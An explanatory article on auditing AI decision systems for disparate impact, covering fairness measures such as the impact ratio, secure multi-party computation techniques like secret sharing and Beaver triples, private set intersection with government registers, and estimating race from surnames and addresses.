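# Auditing AI systems for disparate impact with secure multi-party computation

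## Disparate impact and the data an audit needs

An audit for disparate impact checks whether a decision system, such as software that ranks job applicants or approves loans, disadvantages people of a particular race, sex, age or other protected group. The auditor compares the system's decisions across groups, which requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Often nobody involved has that information or may freely ask for it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several organisations compute a function of their combined data and learn only the output. In an audit, MPC would let them calculate how each group fared without any of them seeing who belongs to which group.

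### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment, also called direct discrimination, occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of such an attribute, as when a lender charges women more than men with identical finances. Disparate impact, which EU law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule or system that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intends it. The doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which made employers answerable for practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates. Congress later wrote it into statute, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*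 (2026).

Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not prevent disparate impact, because other inputs carry much of the same information. This precaution, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", only stops the model from using the attribute directly.

Suppose an employer's software receives each applicant's home district but not whether the applicant belongs to group A or group B. It selects 55% of applicants from the north of the city and 30% of those from the south, regardless of group. Most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south.

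| | Group A applicants | Group A selected | Group B applicants | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 44 | 20 | 11 |
| South | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 35 |

Within each district, applicants from the two groups succeed at the same rate. Across the whole city, 50 of group A's 100 applicants succeed, compared with 35 of group B's 100.

District is the textbook case, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete group data, uses location to make the same point. District is also an easy case, since anyone who sees the list of inputs can question it. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), an early proposal for MPC-based fairness checks, gives a harder one. Some car insurers price policies with devices that record driving in great detail, and such a record might easily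 stand in for a protected attribute even though no single measurement in it looks suspicious. Inspecting the inputs will not show whether it does, so someone has to look at the outcomes by group. An employer or insurer that has deleted the attribute everywhere can no longer draw up the bottom row of the table.

### Two ways to measure a disparity

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision: here 0.50 for group A and 0.35 for group B. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

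impact ratio = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

US enforcement agencies have long judged this ratio by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of what the regulation calls adverse impact. The employer's software fails this test with a ratio of 0.70. To reach 0.80, it would have had to select 40 applicants from group B instead of 35.

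Failing the rule is only a sign of disparate impact, because the definition also depends on whether the selection procedure is justified. An employer has a defence if it can show that the procedure was related to the job and necessary to the business. Selecting people because they live in the north of the city is unlikely to meet that standard. The rule's future is also uncertain, though its arithmetic is useful either way. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the US Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, but the opinion neither amends the anti-discrimination statute nor ends private and state-law claims.

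Some researchers subtract the two selection rates instead of dividing them. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, call the difference the demographic disparity, and in the example it is 0.15. The choice of measure matters when selection is rare. If the employer selected 5% of one group and 3.5% of the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would shrink to 0.015 and look negligible.

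Neither figure reflects who deserved the favourable decision. To measure that, an auditor can use the true-positive rate, which is the share of a group's qualified people whom the system approves. The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between two groups' rates. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, so the impact ratio is 1.0, and 50 applicants in each group would repay. In group A the lender approves 45 of those 50. In group B it approves only 30 of them and gives the other 20 loans to people who will default. The true-positive rates are 0.90 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. A creditworthy applicant from group B is four times as likely to be refused as one from group A, even though the impact ratio is 1.0.

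Equality of opportunity is the requirement that this gap be zero. Kilbertus and colleagues list it among six conditions that each require a rate to be equal across groups. The six rates are accuracy, the true-positive rate, the true-negative rate, the share of positive predictions that are correct, the share of negative predictions that are correct, and the selection rate.

These measures all require the protected attribute, but they differ in what else an auditor must know. He et al. describe what an auditor of hiring can measure with different data. With only the applicants' protected attributes, the auditor can determine only whether the applicant pool is representative. Adding the hiring decisions gives selection rates, and hence the impact ratio. Measuring whether equally qualified people had equal chances also requires data on their qualifications, such as education and work experience.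 The problem is worse in lending, because the lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Why nobody has the data

Software for calculating disparate impact is plentiful. *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand* (2020) reviews six free toolkits for measuring and reducing bias, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, and finds that all of them need demographic data, which practitioners can find extremely hard to get.

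Auditors lack demographic data partly because people are reluctant to share it. An applicant who suspects an employer of discriminating has little reason to tell that employer their ethnicity, particularly when, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out, sharing it doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Even an honest employer can suffer a data breach. Wang and colleagues add that some people hide their gender when they apply for work in a field dominated by the opposite sex, because they fear discrimination. An auditor would most like to examine how these applicants are treated.

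The law also restricts collection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, sexual orientation and similar attributes by default. Consent is the usual exception, but it is unreliable in hiring because a job seeker can hardly refuse an employer freely. Under such rules, many organisations do not ask for the data. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* reports that privacy concerns often take precedence over fairness checks because organisations are unclear how to balance the two. An organisation that never asks also avoids awkward findings, so it has little reason of its own to solve the problem. Some practitioners instead estimate the attribute, for example race from names and addresses, and accept errors that can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

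The model is also confidential, and its owner may regard it as a trade secret. But an auditor needs some access to it to test it on new cases or to confirm which model produced a set of decisions.

Each participant in an audit has something to contribute and something to protect. The affected person is the applicant or borrower the decision is about, who knows their own protected attribute and wants fair treatment without disclosing it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system to make or support decisions. It holds the decisions and usually the other facts about each person, and it wants to keep the model secret. A deployer may have bought the model from a separate developer, which then has its own secrets to protect. The auditor computes the disparity and needs a figure it can defend if challenged. A regulator, such as a data protection authority or an anti-discrimination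 agency, may demand the audit, act on its result or take part in it directly. A third party is an independent body that the others bring in because they will not hand their data to each other. One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the design of Kilbertus and colleagues, for instance, the regulator also acts as the auditor.

### The trusted third party

The older answer to the dilemma is to put that independent body in charge of the sensitive data. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) observed that organisations might lack data on gender, ethnicity, sexuality or disability for legal, institutional or commercial reasons, and so could not diagnose indirect discrimination in their own systems. They proposed that trusted third parties selectively store the data needed to discover discrimination and to build fairness constraints into models. Their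 two other proposals do not supply the missing data. One is online platforms where organisations share what they have learned about fairness problems, and the other is exploratory analysis that looks for suspicious patterns without the sensitive attributes, to produce hypotheses for later testing.

In the simplest arrangement, applicants report their protected attributes to the third party, together with an identifier. The deployer sends its decisions with the same identifiers. The third party matches the two lists and reports that 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 35 of 100 in the other were selected. The deployer never sees anyone's protected attributes. Wang and colleagues describe more ambitious versions, in which the third party warns the deployer about correlations in the data (between race and postal code, say) or cleans the data before the deployer trains a model on it. They cite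 a related working example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which provides data and infrastructure for auditing facial recognition systems for bias.

The weakness is that the third party still sees everything. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that a person may trust the third party's intentions and still worry that others will hack it. If the audit is to test the model itself, the deployer also has to reveal its model to the third party, which it may refuse to do for commercial reasons. Wang and colleagues note that the data can leak from each additional organisation that receives it, and that the arrangement brings legal and administrative costs. They add that a deployer that cannot see the attributes cannot check or debug them, which makes complicated repairs to a biased model impractical.

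A third party can estimate group rates accurately only if enough people respond, and many will not when disclosure is voluntary. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which develops MPC protocols for monitoring hiring software, notes that the sample will misrepresent the applicants if willingness to respond varies with the protected attribute or the hiring outcome. Cryptography does not correct this bias directly, though at most better protection might persuade more people to take part.

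### What multi-party computation promises

MPC keeps the division of labour without letting any organisation read the protected attributes. In Kilbertus and colleagues' design, a person's browser splits the protected attribute into two random-looking numbers, called secret shares, and sends one to the deployer and the other to the regulator. Neither share alone reveals anything about the attribute. The two organisations then run a protocol on their shares to learn whether the model meets an agreed fairness condition. The regulator does not learn the model, and neither organisation learns anyone's attribute.

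That design is less private than a short description suggests, because the regulator reads the other facts about each person. Kilbertus and colleagues write that a variant could hide those facts too, but it would take about twice the computation and make it harder for the regulator to check that the data people supply is correct. MPC also doesn't always remove the third party. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, the deployer holds one share and a third party holds the other. But the third party can do less with what it holds, and a thief who copied its entire database would get only meaningless numbers.

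Outside AI, the Boston Women's Workforce Council has used MPC to measure wage gaps by gender and race without any participant having to reveal its private data, as He and colleagues report. They also see an advantage over differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published figures. MPC adds no noise of its own, which matters in an audit because a group may contain only a few dozen people and a little noise can hide the disparity.

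For the employer in the example, the protocol would take 200 protected attributes and 200 decisions as input and output either the two selection rates, 0.50 and 0.35, or just their ratio, 0.70. A trusted third party could compute the same statistics from a readable list, but with the protocol, no such list exists as long as the organisations holding the shares never combine them.

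## How secure multi-party computation works

The security standard for an MPC protocol is based on an imaginary trusted third party. Suppose the employer and its applicants could send their data to an intermediary that nobody could bribe, hack or compel to disclose it. The intermediary would calculate the two selection rates, send them back and delete everything else. No such intermediary exists, so the parties exchange messages among themselves instead. The protocol is secure if nobody can do more harm through those messages than they could have done with the intermediary.

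### Security as a comparison with the ideal

In *Secure Multiparty Computation*, Lindell (2021) formally defines a protocol as secure if every attack on it has a counterpart in the ideal version with essentially the same effect on everyone's inputs and outputs. In the ideal version, a dishonest participant can only choose which data to send and then read the answer, so a dishonest participant can do nothing more in a real protocol that meets this definition.

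Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal version of it because a list of requirements, such as privacy and correctness, can miss something. For example, privacy alone does not stop a bidder in a sealed auction from turning a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without reading it. The comparison rules this out because everyone in the ideal version submits their data before anyone receives anything.

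The definition also lets people who are not cryptographers judge a proposed audit by asking whether they would accept it if a perfect intermediary ran it. The basic guarantee covers only a protocol that runs on its own. Protocols that run alongside others need a stricter property called universal composability, which makes them less efficient.

Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how any number of parties can compute any function securely, even if some of them cheat. A year later Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson did so without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, provided the parties have private channels and enough of them are honest. David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently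 reached a similar result.

The first notable general-purpose implementation, Fairplay, did not appear until 2004, according to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018). It needed more than seven seconds to find the median of 20 small numbers. Protocols have since become more than 100,000 times faster.

### Splitting a value into shares

The computing parties are the organisations that hold the shares and run the protocol. In this example, they are the employer and an independent third party. The applicants only have to submit their data.

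Most protocols use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, the numbers run from 0 to 100, so 102 becomes 1. In this example, 1 stands for group B and 0 for group A. The browser of an applicant from group B draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 65, and sends it to the employer. The browser sends 37 to the third party, because 65 + 37 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. This method is called additive secret sharing.

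The employer learns nothing from 65 because the browser drew it without regard to the applicant's group. The third party learns nothing from 37 either. That share could come from a member of group B whose browser drew 65, or from a member of group A whose browser drew 64. Each draw has a probability of 1 in 101, so 37 is equally likely for either group, and no amount of computing power will help the third party work out the applicant's group from it.

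This works only if every mask (the random number that hides the value) is equally likely. If browsers drew the mask 65 half the time, a third party that received 37 could confidently guess group B.

The wrap-around also helps hide the value. Suppose the browser used ordinary subtraction and sent the third party the value minus the mask. A share of 1 could then come only from group B, and a share of −100 only from group A. Drawing masks from a far wider range would make such revealing shares rare but would not eliminate them, and nobody can draw uniformly from all the whole numbers because there are infinitely many. Keller (2020) calls this weaker guarantee statistical security in *MP-SPDZ*, which describes a software framework with 30 variants of MPC protocols. Modular arithmetic gives a stronger guarantee because every share from 0 to 100 is possible for every value.

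The method extends to any number of parties. With five parties, the browser draws four random numbers and chooses the fifth so that all five add up to the secret value under the modulus. Any four of the five shares still look random. Real systems use a much larger modulus than 101, such as 2<sup>64</sup>, so that totals do not wrap around by accident.

### Adding and multiplying

The parties can add secret values without communicating. Each party adds up the shares it holds, and the results are shares of the total. Here are three applicants, two of them from group B:

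| | Value | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 65 | 37 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 50 | 52 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 26 | 77 |

If the parties reveal 26 and 77, anyone can work out that the group has two members, since 26 + 77 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101. The totals do not show which applicants they are. Multiplying a secret value by a public number is just as easy, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

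Multiplying two secret values is harder. Suppose the hiring decisions are also secret-shared, with 1 for selected and 0 for rejected. To count the selected members of group B, the parties must multiply each applicant's group value, x, by the decision, y, and add up the products. If the shares of x are x₁ and x₂ and those of y are y₁ and y₂, the product is (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), which includes the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁. Neither party can compute these terms alone, because each combines a share that only the employer holds with one that only the third party holds.

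Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the calculation starts, the parties obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab. Neither party knows any of the three values, which together make up a Beaver triple. The parties then reveal x + a and y + b. This is safe because a and b act as masks. The rest follows from an identity:

xy = (x + a)(y + b) − (x + a)b − (y + b)a + ab

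Expanding the right-hand side cancels everything except xy. Both bracketed sums are now public, so the formula only requires multiplying secret values by known numbers and adding the results, which each party can do alone.

For a selected applicant from group B, x and y are both 1. Suppose the triple is a = 30, b = 7 and ab = 210, which is 8 modulo 101.

| | Value | Employer's share | Third party's share |
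|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 65 | 37 |
| y | 1 | 20 | 82 |
| a | 30 | 50 | 81 |
| b | 7 | 90 | 18 |
| ab | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The parties reveal x + a = 31 and y + b = 8. Their product is 248, or 46 modulo 101. One party, here the employer, includes this public product in its share:

- Employer: 46 − 31 × 90 − 8 × 50 + 3 = 91 (modulo 101)
- Third party: −31 × 18 − 8 × 81 + 5 = 11 (modulo 101)

The new shares add up to 102, which is 1, the correct product. Neither party has learned x or y.

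Each multiplication needs a new triple, because if the parties used the same *a* to mask two applicants' values, subtracting one revealed sum from the other would show whether the applicants belonged to the same group. The parties can still handle all 200 applicants at once, because multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages.

According to lecture slides from Stanford, a separate dealer can hand out the triples, or the parties can run a protocol to make them. Using a dealer is simpler, but the dealer knows the masks, so it must not see the messages in which the parties reveal the masked values. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of MPC protocols, describes two ways for the parties to make triples themselves. One uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. The other uses oblivious transfer, which lets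 a receiver get one of a sender's two messages without revealing which one or learning the other. Both use a lot of computing resources, but the parties can run them in advance because triples don't depend on anyone's data.

Keller's timings suggest that the counting itself is fast. In one test, the framework multiplied two secret lists of 100,000 numbers item by item and added up the products, which is the same calculation as counting the selected members of a group among 100,000 applicants. Without protection against cheating, the calculation took 0.9 seconds with two parties and 0.03 seconds with three. All the parties ran on one machine, so a real network would add delay.

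### Equality tests, division and branching

Some audits need to test whether a secret value equals a particular number. Suppose applicants choose one of eight ethnic categories, numbered 0 to 7, and the parties want to count those who chose category 3. For each applicant, the parties need shares of 1 if the choice was 3 and shares of 0 otherwise.

The parties can test whether a secret category is 3 with a technique that Keller calls "mask-and-open". Working modulo 8, they subtract 3 from the category, which leaves 0 if it matches. They then add a random mask and reveal the sum. The sum equals the mask only if the category was 3, so the parties compare the two digit by digit, using the shares they hold of the mask's three binary digits.

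Suppose the mask is 5, or 101 in binary. If the applicant chose category 3, the sum is also 101 and every digit agrees. If the applicant chose category 4, the sum is 6, or 110, and only the first digit agrees. For each digit, the parties can compute, without communicating, their shares of a result that is 1 if the digits agree and 0 if they don't. Multiplying the three results gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

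Testing three digits takes two multiplications, and testing a 64-bit number takes 63. Finding the larger of two secret numbers also requires working on individual digits. An audit can avoid some of these tests by having each applicant's browser submit a separate 0 or 1 for every category.

Division is worse, because modular division doesn't give the ordinary quotient. Modulo 101, 35 divided by 50 is 31, because 31 × 50 = 1,550, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. This is correct modular arithmetic, but an auditor needs 0.70.

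To get 0.70, the parties must represent fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale, which is called fixed-point arithmetic. For example, 0.35 might become 350 thousandths, though software uses powers of two instead of thousandths. Addition works as before. But multiplying 350 thousandths by 500 thousandths gives 175,000 millionths, and the parties must drop three digits to return to the agreed scale. They cannot see the digits, so they need another protocol to do this. A more efficient version of that protocol rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the part being dropped.

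Keller's framework uses Goldschmidt's algorithm for division. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, bringing the bottom closer to 1 and the top closer to the answer. Starting from 0.35/0.50, multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.525/0.75, multiplying by 1.25 gives about 0.656/0.938, and multiplying by 1.0625 gives about 0.697/0.996. The top approaches 0.70. Each step has to wait for the one before, and the parties must drop digits again each time. Before the first step, they must also scale the bottom number into a suitable range without seeing how large it is. If the counts are safe to publish, revealing them before dividing is much easier.

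Ordinary computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which consist of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. To add two of them, a computer lines up the points. In MPC the exponents are secret, so the parties must shift the digits by an amount they cannot see. This requires comparisons and multiplications, which fixed-point addition does not, so Keller prefers fixed-point arithmetic.

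Branching causes a similar problem. An ordinary program checks a condition and runs only the branch that applies. If the computing parties did this, they could tell from the branch whether the secret condition was true. They therefore calculate both results, u and v, and combine them using the condition c, which is 1 or 0:

result = c × u + (1 − c) × v

The parties have to compute both branches of any conditional that depends on secret data. Likewise, a loop whose length depends on secret data has to run for the maximum number of steps, unless the parties are willing to reveal when it stopped.

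### Garbled circuits

Yao's garbled circuits, which he presented in talks during the 1980s, let two parties compute without secret-sharing every intermediate value. The parties write the calculation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. One party, the generator, assigns random labels to the 0 and 1 on every wire and encrypts each gate's table of results, so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the matching output label. It sends the other party the encrypted tables and the labels for its own data. The other party gets the labels for its data by oblivious transfer, which keeps that data hidden from the generator. It then works through the circuit gate by gate, seeing only labels, and the generator reveals which bits the final labels represent. The number of message rounds does not grow with the length of the calculation, but the tables are large. When De Viti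 and colleagues ran 1,024 comparisons, garbled circuits were faster than the other protocols with the same level of security but sent a very large amount of data, because every bit became a 128-bit label. On slower connections, a three-party protocol that also protected against cheating was faster.

### Curious parties, cheating parties and collusion

An MPC protocol is secure only against certain kinds of misconduct. Semi-honest security holds as long as every computing party follows the protocol, even if a party tries to learn more from what it receives. This protects against accidental leaks and curiosity. Malicious security holds even if a computing party departs from the protocol.

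The difference matters in an audit. In the running example, the employer selected 35 applicants from group B and needed 40 to reach an impact ratio of 0.80. With a semi-honest protocol, it could add 5 to its share of the count. The revealed total would be 40, and the third party couldn't detect the change. The employer could do this without knowing anything about the applicants' groups.

Maliciously secure protocols based on additive sharing prevent this with authentication tags. The parties hold shares of a secret key, k, that none of them knows. For every secret value x, they also hold shares of the tag kx. An employer that adds 5 to x must also add 5k to the tag, which requires guessing k. The guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right modulo 101, but practically no chance with a 128-bit modulus. The parties also have to check their Beaver triples, since a false triple produces a false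 product, and these checks use up more triples. For garbled circuits, the generator can make many copies of the circuit and let the other party open and check a random selection. De Viti and colleagues say that 40 or more copies are usual.

Lindell also describes covert security, a compromise in which the other parties catch a cheater with a chosen probability. It suits organisations that would lose more from exposure than they could gain by cheating. But a cheater who escapes detection may learn someone's data.

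A protocol's security depends on how many computing parties collude by pooling their shares, as well as on how those parties behave. Some protocols are secure only with an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. Others tolerate a dishonest majority, usually every party but one. A two-party protocol is useful only if it tolerates a dishonest majority, because one corrupt party is already half.

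Multiplication takes much less work with an honest majority. In a common three-party design, the browser splits each value into three additive shares and gives each party a different two of them. For any two shares, some party holds both, so it can calculate cross terms such as x₁y₂ by itself. The parties then need only a short exchange to restore the original pattern of shares, without Beaver triples or oblivious transfer. The drawback is that any two parties together hold all three shares, so they could reconstruct the value if they colluded.

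For larger groups, protocols often use Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret value in a random curve. For example, the line 1 + 40z modulo 101 hides the secret 1, which is its value at z = 0. Three parties each receive one of the values at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 41, 81 and 20. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. A curve of higher degree requires more parties to reconstruct it.

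Keller measured the overhead of each kind of security by running the same task under several protocols. The task was one round of training for a simple statistical model on 1,280 examples, which took more than a million multiplications. Every protocol in the table tolerates one corrupt party and works modulo 2<sup>64</sup>.

| | Three parties, honest majority | Two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 0.62 seconds, 62 MB sent | 27.52 seconds, 8,173 MB sent |
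| Malicious | 11.09 seconds, 249 MB sent | 973.17 seconds, 109,189 MB sent |

Malicious security made the task about 18 times slower with three parties and 35 times slower with two. The timings are from 2020 on neighbouring machines, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. A basic audit of 200 applicants needs only a few hundred multiplications, so even the slowest combination would probably be tolerable. Speed is a better reason to settle for semi-honest security when the parties have to run a large model inside the protocol.

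The three-party protocols are faster than the two-party ones, but they do not resist collusion better. It takes two colluding organisations to break either arrangement, and adding a third raises the number of possible pairs from one to three. The third organisation adds protection against collusion only if the parties use a slower protocol that tolerates two corrupt members.

A protocol that is secure against cheating may still fail to produce a result. If fewer than half of the parties are corrupt and suitable communication channels are available, some protocols always deliver the answer to everyone. Lindell explains that protocols cannot guarantee this in general without an honest majority. Most instead provide security with abort, in which the honest parties either receive a correct answer or stop. An employer in a two-party audit could therefore block the result by refusing to continue.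 Depending on the order of the final messages, it might see the impact ratio of 0.70 before the third party does and then withhold it.

### False inputs and revealing outputs

An MPC protocol accepts whatever inputs people send, as a perfect intermediary would. In Lindell's example, two people want to know who earns more, and one can appear to by entering the highest salary allowed while following the protocol faithfully. In an audit, an applicant can report the wrong group and an employer can enter decisions it never made. Even a protocol secure against malicious parties will then calculate an exact impact ratio from false data. The parties can require digitally signed inputs and check the signatures inside the protocol, though this adds computation. A signature shows who vouched for a value, which helps only if that person or organisation had reason to get it right.

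Like a trusted intermediary, MPC returns the correct answer even if that answer reveals someone's private data. If two people use MPC to calculate their average salary, each can double the result and subtract their own salary to learn the other's, even though the protocol has worked correctly. An audit has the same problem when a group contains only one applicant, because the group's selection rate then reveals the hiring decision for that person.

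## Collecting protected attributes and linking them to decisions

An MPC protocol works on secret shares, so somebody has to create those shares from a person's race, sex or disability. An auditor can get the attribute from four sources, which differ in who sees the unprotected value and whether the person can refuse.

| Source of the attribute | Who sees the raw value, and when | Can the person refuse? |
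|---|---|---|
| The person's own device splits the answer | Nobody else, at any time | Yes |
| A third party collects the answer, splits it and deletes it | The third party, until it deletes the answer | Yes |
| A government register | The agency, which already holds it | Usually not |
| An estimate from other data | Nobody, but whoever makes the estimate sees a guess | No |

### Asking the people concerned

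Splitting the answer on the applicant's own device, as in Kilbertus and colleagues' browser-based design, protects privacy best. But applicants still have to trust the program that does the splitting. If the program comes from the employer's website, the employer could change it to send back a copy of each answer, and few applicants would notice.

According to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*, Apple checked for bias in a feature that adds identity cards to iPhones by analysing the demographic data of users who opted in. The analysis ran on their phones and added statistical noise, and Apple set a 90-day limit on keeping the data.

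In *Co-designing for Compliance*, a third party collects the answers:

1. The recruitment platform redirects the applicant to the third party's web page and passes along a pseudonymous identifier, which stands for the application but contains no name.
2. The applicant decides whether to state the attribute. The third party turns any answer into a number, such as 1 for group B.
3. The third party draws a random mask and makes two shares. It sends one to the employer and keeps the other, both filed under the identifier.
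4. The third party deletes the answer and the mask.

A hacker inside the third party's server could copy answers as they arrived, and outsiders cannot easily confirm the deletion. The reason for accepting this risk is that consent is legally stronger when applicants give it to an independent body instead of the employer, and only after they know the hiring result. The third party's page could instead split the answer in the applicant's browser, which would keep the legal advantage without exposing the raw value.

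The identifier links the attribute to the decision. The employer knows which applicant the identifier refers to and whether that person got the job, while the third party doesn't need the applicant's name. During the computation, the two organisations match their records by identifier and count how many people in each group got the job.

If the employer received shares only for people who answered, it would know who had declined. The third party therefore creates dummy shares for everyone else, using −1 in place of a group number. Suppose the employer's share is the value plus the mask, modulo 101. A share of 19 could come from someone who declined and drew the mask 20, or from a member of group B who drew 18. The employer cannot tell which, as long as real and dummy shares arrive in the same way and at the same time. The protocol finds the dummies with an equality test and multiplies them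 by 0. It must also exclude them from the denominators, or every refusal would make the groups look smaller than they are.

### Joining a register without sharing it

A government agency may already know people's race or sex from a census. But legal, policy and ethical constraints often prevent it from sharing the data (Lazovich, 2024, *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection*). Private set intersection lets two organisations find the overlap between their lists without exchanging them. One variant reveals only how many people are on both lists and the total of some value recorded for each of them. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues) describes the version that Google used for several years to measure how much people spent after seeing an advertisement.

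In an audit, the agency would list the members of group B. The employer would list its applicants, with a 1 for each person selected and a 0 for each person rejected. The number of people on both lists is the number of applicants from group B, and the sum of their values is the number of them selected.

First, both sides turn each person's ID into a number with the same public hash function, a fixed procedure whose results look random. Hashing alone would hide little, because anyone could hash the IDs of known people and compare the results. Each side therefore also raises the numbers to its own secret power. The order of the two powers doesn't affect the result, just as cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same answer as doing so in reverse.

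Suppose the agency's secret power is 3, the employer's is 5, and the arithmetic is modulo 47. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the power. The agency's list for group B contains Ada, Ben and Cem. Three people applied to the employer, which selected Ada and Dora and rejected Cem.

| | Hashed ID | Agency's power only | Employer's power only | Both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
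| Ada | 2 | 8 | 32 | 9 |
| Ben | 16 | 7 | – | 28 |
| Cem | 4 | 17 | 37 | 34 |
| Dora | 42 | – | 24 | 6 |

1. The agency sends 17, 8 and 7 in random order.
2. The employer raises these to its own power and returns 28, 34 and 9, again in random order. It also sends its applicants as 24, 32 and 37, each with an encrypted decision.
3. The agency raises the applicants' numbers to its power and gets 6, 9 and 34. Two of these match numbers that the employer returned, so two applicants belong to group B.
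4. The agency adds up the two matching decisions using homomorphic encryption, without decrypting them. The employer decrypts the total, which is 1.

The selection rate for group B is therefore 1/2. The agency cannot trace the 9 back to Ada because the employer shuffled the list, and the employer never sees which of its applicants matched.

With 100,000 entries on each side, Ion and colleagues' protocol took about 74 seconds of computing and cost less than a tenth of a cent. An audit can run it once for each group. It takes less computing for the agency to send its list in batches, one per group, and for the employer to shuffle only within each batch. The agency can also stop before the sum is computed if the overlap is too small.

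The US Census Bureau's emerging-technology team, xD, has built a demonstration for federal agencies, which it describes in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025). One side holds a list of people in a demographic group. The other holds a model's results for a list of people, with a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one. If N people are on both lists and the model was right about K of them, its accuracy for that group is K/N. If the 1s and 0s instead recorded whether each person was hired, the same calculation would give the group's selection rate.

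xD presented the demonstration as an application of Google's protocol, called Private Join and Compute, but its code was a simplified version of Facebook's Private-ID library. One end ran on cloud.gov, a government hosting service, and the other on a local computer. Much of the engineering that xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) recounts went into getting the two ends to communicate, because cloud.gov's external connections did not support the library's usual method. The data were public, so the demonstration showed that the software could run on government infrastructure, but it did not test an audit of confidential records. xD hopes the Census Bureau will eventually offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service" to trusted partners.

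The protocol needs both sides to use the same identifiers. "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" have unrelated hashes, so a spelling difference prevents a match. If clerks misspell one group's names more often, the audit will miss a larger share of that group. A register can also be out of date or differ from how people describe themselves.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants about their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) therefore estimated it when checking these lenders for discrimination. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address. For each racial group, BISG multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to the group by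 the share of the whole group that lives in the person's area. It then divides each product by the sum of the products to get the probability that the person belongs to that group.

In a hypothetical example, an applicant named Smith lives in an area with 1,000 white and 2,000 Black residents, in a country with 200 million white and 40 million Black people. The example leaves out other groups. According to *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, 70.90% of Smiths are white and 23.11% are Black.

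| | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in the area | Product, in millionths | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.709 | 5 in a million | 3.5 | 23% |
| Black | 0.231 | 50 in a million | 11.6 | 77% |

Based on the address alone, the probability that the applicant is Black would be 67%. The surname raises that probability because Smith is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans.

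The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group. This is doubtful, since relatives often share a name and live near each other. The calculation also depends on census tables that leave out rare surnames, many of them from minority groups, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes. Still, the group that BISG rates most likely is usually the right one. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters.

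Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong disparity. Suppose 100 applicants named Smith live in this area, of whom exactly 77 are Black and 23 are white. The employer selects 23 of the Black applicants (30%) and 14 of the white applicants (61%). An auditor who assigns everyone to their likeliest group labels all 100 as Black and has no white applicants to compare them with. The usual alternative is to count each applicant as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one. But the 37 selected applicants have the same weights as everyone else, so the estimated selection rate is 37% for both groups.

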